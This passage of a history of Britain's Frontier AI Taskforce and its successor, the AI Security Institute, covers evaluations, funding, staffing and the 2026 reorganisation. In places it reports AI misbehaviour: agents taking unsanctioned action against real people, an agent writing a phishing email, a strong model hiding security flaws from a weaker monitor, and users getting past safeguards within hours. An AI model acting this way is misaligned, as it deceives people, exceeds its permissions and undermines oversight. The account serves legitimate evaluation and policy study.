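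Other researchers have since made the scenario more like a standard test. *When Agents Collude* (2026) adds versions in which the agent may face deletion if the firm misses its target, regulators are watching closely, or the agent has already rejected the tip as unethical. AISI has also reported misbehaviour outside invented stories. In 2026 it disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". This makes the general worry behind the demonstration harder to dismiss, though it does not show that the trading agent had hidden aims.

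### The early case studies

In February 2024 AISI published three case studies, on misuse, bias and autonomous agents. The misuse study included its findings on safeguards. AISI wrote that "the AI Safety Institute" had done the misuse research before the summit, but the institute did not exist then, so this was the Taskforce's work. AISI presents the studies of bias and agents as summaries of what it had shown at Bletchley, so they also began under the Taskforce.

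To study cyber attacks, experts at Trail of Bits divided an attack into stages and each stage into small tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or getting stolen data out of a network. They scored language models against expert performance on each task and concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which a model would make a novice more capable or faster. One example was inventing a convincing person for a social network, which someone could repeat thousands of times to spread disinformation.

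The study had no comparison group of novices working without a model, as AISI acknowledged, so it could not measure uplift. AISI also reported that models and web searches often gave people about the same information. Models sometimes had an advantage because they could coach a user and help when something went wrong, but they were also "frequently wrong" and could leave a novice worse off.

In 2023 the Taskforce could say only that a model might help a beginner. AISI has since measured part of that help, at least in biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those using a frontier model as for those with only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that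 would mean about 54% of the other group. The true figure could plausibly be from 2.8 to 7.9 times, but even the lower end is a large effect. Writing instructions is still easier than carrying them out in a laboratory.

The Taskforce's researchers also gave a series of models 101 questions on microbiology. The 2021 models answered about 5% correctly, and the 2023 models answered 60% correctly. With 101 questions, chance might move the second figure by about ten percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the improvement. Answering questions is only part of a biologist's work, however. This result is also the closest thing in AISI's account to evidence on unpredictable progress, though AISI put it under misuse and did not connect it with that session.

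Faculty collaborated on the safeguards work. With basic prompting, users immediately got past a model's safeguards and obtained help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took "just a couple of hours". Sometimes these methods were unnecessary because the safeguards did not respond to a harmful request. AISI did not name the models or give a success rate, so this is closer to a demonstration than an evaluation. It is still useful because people can share a method that reliably gets around a safeguard, so one such method is a problem even if 99 others fail.

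The careers test for bias was new, but the Taskforce also repeated a published study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues. Its researchers gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and kept the first 12 images from each, which stopped them from picking the worst. The newer models made better pictures but still produced stereotypes. In some cases, the prompt "a poor white person" produced mostly faces that were not white.

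The study of agents included an experiment by METR in which an agent was told only to steal the login details of a student volunteer. The agent made a plan, and in one attempt it researched the student accurately and wrote an email asking for his details. It then failed to set up an email account and a fake university website. AISI concluded that models of the time regularly got stuck and were not good enough at deceiving people.

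Redwood Research studied how people might use a weaker model to supervise a more capable one. A strong model wrote code with deliberate security flaws, and a weaker model tried to find them but missed about half. This result is difficult to judge without the number of false alarms, which AISI did not give, because a checker that called every program unsafe would miss no flaws but would be useless.

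Later results came from the institute. For example, the AI Security Institute says the tests it reported in May 2024 took place that April.

### What outsiders had proposed

In July, soon after Hogarth's appointment, Jack Clark (2023) ranked possible jobs for the Taskforce in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce wanted to test, but wrote in a personal capacity. His first priority was for the Taskforce to be able to question any frontier model. He thought it could do about 90% of this through the developers' own systems, without a copy of the model's weights. His next priority was testing for misuse and for models that do not act as people intend. He ranked studying effects on society lower, because universities and others could do it just as well, and put grants last.

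The Taskforce did much of what Clark had suggested, though probably not because of him. It tested for misuse, worked with partners on deception and used existing models. It gave more attention to society than he had suggested, which led to its most complete evaluation, the careers test. That decision seems right in hindsight, even if a university could have done the same work.

Clark also thought such a programme would need 15 to 20 people, including six engineers to run the models and tests, five to ten people to design evaluations, and a full-time leader. In September the Taskforce had ten expert researchers and a part-time chair, so it was attempting a similar programme with a smaller team and only a few weeks left before the summit.

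Apollo Research's *The UK AI Safety Summit* recommended that each evaluator present its own methods and findings at the demonstrations, followed by questions to a panel. Apollo particularly wanted to include researchers who had written about the limits of evaluations, so that delegates would understand what the tests could not do. Apollo was itself an evaluator and would have benefited from the attention, but this was good advice for a mostly non-technical audience.

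The Taskforce accepted the idea of demonstrations but had its own staff present at least one of them. It is unclear whether delegates could question the researchers or heard much about the limits. AISI explained those limits well in its written account three months later, but the companies and governments had already made their agreement on testing.

Clark had made a related point in July. He had found in hundreds of conversations that policymakers assumed good tests already existed, when evaluation was "hard, poorly understood, and relatively underdeveloped". He thought the Taskforce could do something useful just by trying to evaluate models properly and reporting how difficult it was. Ten-minute demonstrations of models doing alarming things were not a good way to show that difficulty.

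## From temporary taskforce to AI Safety Institute

Good evaluations take a long time to develop, and testers have to adapt them for each new generation of models. A taskforce, which in British government normally lasts less than two years, is poorly suited to this work. When ministers turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, they set no end date, gave it a settled set of jobs and promised it a yearly budget instead of a single launch sum. AISI remained part of DSIT and still had no legal powers of its own.

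### The founding paper

Sunak announced the institute in a speech on 26 October. Four days later, the Frontier AI Taskforce ended its second progress report with a section headed "A home for AI Safety research", which said the taskforce's work would continue at the institute. The section described the institute's mission in almost the same words the government used at the launch on 2 November, so officials had settled its purpose before the summit began.

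The UK government wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the paper it published for the launch, that the Taskforce would become "a permanent feature of the AI ecosystem". It called the Taskforce "the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI" and the institute "the first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety". Both descriptions could be true because the two were more or less the same organisation.

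The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This suited a permanent body better than the Taskforce's mission of building a research team, which the Taskforce could in principle finish. But it is hard to tell whether the institute has minimised surprise, and it could fulfil the mission by predicting a disaster without preventing it. A year later, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, instead described the mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems".

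The paper gave the institute three functions to begin with:

- testing advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and effects on society
- doing basic research on AI safety
- helping governments, companies, researchers and the public to share information

The first was the Taskforce's existing work. The second went well beyond the short projects the Taskforce had run before the summit. The government thought there might be "fundamental limitations" in what evaluations could reveal, so it also wanted research on better tests and new tools for governing AI. One possible project would address the problem that evaluators can underestimate a system. Another would develop a secure way to fine-tune models with sensitive data, which would help officials keep a company from seeing what they were testing for.

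The third function was mostly new too. AI companies had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and competition law limited what they could tell one another. The institute could pass information between the companies and the government, and among the companies themselves. The government also suggested that the institute might help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI systems already in use. All this was to be voluntary. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in Britain's approach.

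The government said the institute was "not a regulator", would not decide how the government regulated AI, and would not be responsible for any company's decision to release a model.

### The money

The Taskforce started with £100 million and no public commitment to further funding. The government later promised to continue its 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", but did not state the amount. AISI now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. At that rate, the original £100 million would have lasted about 18 months.

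The promise was conditional on the institute demonstrating "the continued requirement for that level of public funds", which left the Treasury free to cut its budget if ministers lost interest. The Sunak government also could not bind its successors. Still, the promise gave the institute a much better basis for planning than the Taskforce had. A researcher deciding whether to leave a university could expect the team to exist in three years, and an engineer could build testing software that colleagues would use on several generations of models. Ilott and Leung later wrote that the institute's sets of tests had taken "thousands of hours" to build.

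### What carried over

The staff and the safety work moved across almost intact, as the table shows.

| Part of the Taskforce | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Chair | Hogarth stayed. |
| Director | Ilott stayed until 2025. |
| Researchers | They became the core of the institute's team, though two of the best-known recruits soon left. |
| Partners | The network grew from 11 organisations to more than 20 by February 2024. |
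| Companies' promises of access | The government said it would ask the companies to extend them to the institute. |
| Advisory board | It was to advise the institute, but there is little trace of it after May 2024. |
| Work on public services and British capability | It stayed elsewhere in DSIT. |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's register of Hogarth's interests is good evidence of the continuity between the Taskforce and the Institute. It records his first term as a single appointment, as chair of the AI Safety Institute "(formerly the AI Foundation Model Taskforce)", and ministers did not need to reappoint him when the Taskforce became an institute.

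The government promised in the founding paper that it would soon start looking for a chief executive. It does not appear to have appointed one. Ilott, who had run the Taskforce's team, was still in charge a year later, with the title of director.

The table also lists the companies' promises. Even if the institute was the Taskforce under another name, the government had to make sure that these promises still applied, because the companies had made them to the Taskforce specifically, in public statements that nobody could enforce. The founding paper described the original pledge only as "priority access".

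The advisory board is the hardest part to trace. In the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report, from May 2024, Hogarth thanked its members for their support "over the past year". AISI's current description of its leadership does not mention a board. DSIT may have let it lapse, as it had with the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, or the members may still give advice informally.

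### The first months

Hogarth treated the Taskforce's history as the institute's own. In February 2024 he wrote that "we" had been operating for almost eight months, although the institute was only three months old.

Hogarth reported 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years of frontier AI experience, an average of about seven years each. The total was only 18 years higher than the 150 that the Taskforce reported in October, which would have meant about 20 people at the same average. He also set a target that outsiders could check, a team of 50 to 60 by the end of 2024. In May he reported more than 30 researchers and left out their years of experience, which improved the reporting.

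David Krueger had returned to academic work and advocacy by February. Rumman Chowdhury, whose arrival the Taskforce had announced three months earlier, was also leaving, partly to focus on other projects. Hogarth wrote that the institute and Chowdhury would "find other ways of collaborating". Her departure was a setback for the work on social harms, but Hogarth announced in the same report that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead that work.

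The other new research director was Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI. He was known for "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge answers that are too difficult to check directly. When the Taskforce was hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit had doubted that it would get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving may have joined partly because the institute was meant to last longer than the Taskforce, though Hogarth did not give that as the reason.

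Hogarth also published praise for the institute from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Their support was useful because the institute relied on their companies' cooperation, but it was odd for an independent tester to advertise it.

By May the institute had signed an agreement to work with its new American counterpart, announced a partnership with Canada's and planned an office in San Francisco. A temporary taskforce would have found this harder, since a foreign government has little reason to plan joint work with a team that may not exist next year. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung counted ten similar bodies in an international network and reported several joint tests with the American institute.

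### Permanence without a law

Ilott and Leung also welcomed the new Labour government's plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would mean defining it in an Act of Parliament. They called this "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence required". Until such an Act passed, ministers could rename, move or close the institute without a change in the law.

Parliament could give the institute a statutory footing without the power to demand models, which would leave its testing voluntary. Two years later, the institute had neither the footing nor the power. It lost 17 days of early access because of the White House's intervention that autumn, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

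The institute has nevertheless lasted through a change of governing party, two changes of prime minister and the end of DSIT, the department that housed it.

### New name, new leaders and a new home

The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute dates the change to 14 February, though Hogarth's register lists him as its chair under that name from 10 February. SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* quotes the official reason, that the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse.

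The founding paper had already put both safety and security within the institute's scope, so the change of name was mainly a change of emphasis. In 2023 the government had listed bias, privacy and discrimination among the first things to test for. The examples AISI now gives of its research include how AI influences people and how society can withstand its effects, but not bias, which was the subject of the Taskforce's careers test.

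Ilott left in August 2025 to become interim director general for AI at DSIT. According to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, that made him responsible for both the institute and the department's work on AI's opportunities. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. The same month, the prime minister made Jade Leung his AI adviser, and she split her time between that job and the institute (the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*).

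In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved the institute closer to his own office. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reports that a ministerial statement of 21 July transferred responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, with changes taking effect that day "where possible". A minister then told the Lords that the institute would be part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the prime minister directly. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, who was worried about the disruption, said in the same debate that a reorganisation takes 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models".

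The government does not appear to have announced when it completed the transfer. AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT in late November, but that is probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office now publishes the announcements about AISI's leaders.

Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026, when Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete, an entrepreneur and former AI adviser to the prime minister, had "played a key role" in establishing the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances. She is now vice-chair of the institute and a part-time fellow at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

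According to AISI, Hogarth is still its chair, a post he has held under all four of the organisation's names. His last term in DSIT's register ended on 9 December 2025, so ministers presumably extended it, but they do not seem to have published a notice.

The institute has the prime minister's attention again. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent Burnham a letter about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to MPs the next day, including a warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He credited Sunak with creating "a global asset", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says the institute will publish proposals for international standards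 before the next G20 meeting. Officials wrote in the same announcement that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected".

### The AI Taskforce of 2026

Burnham's reorganisation also created a body called the AI Taskforce, which is easy to confuse with the 2023 taskforce. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that the new body's senior official is Ollie Ilott. The other details in the last column come from the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

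| | The Taskforce of 2023 | The AI Taskforce of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | DSIT | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| Chair | Ian Hogarth, an investor | Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister |
| Responsible minister | The Technology Secretary | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister |
| Senior official | Ollie Ilott, as director | Ollie Ilott, as director general |
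| Main work | Testing the most advanced models for danger | AI strategy, economic growth and better public services |

Ministers presented both the 2023 and 2026 taskforces as following the example of the Vaccine Taskforce, and both chairs had direct access to the prime minister. But the 2026 AI Taskforce did not grow out of the 2023 one and does not replace AISI. Leung has roles at both AISI and the 2026 taskforce, where she is security adviser. It is not clear whether de Zoete reports to Ilott. If he does, one official is again responsible for both promoting AI and testing its dangers, as at DSIT.

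The 2026 AI Taskforce is in some ways closer than AISI to what ministers announced in April 2023, because it leads on getting public services to use AI. Another part of the April plan, building up British capability, is now partly the job of the Sovereign AI Unit, which moved to the business department when DSIT closed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should stay out of public-sector deployment because the work would overstretch its technical staff.
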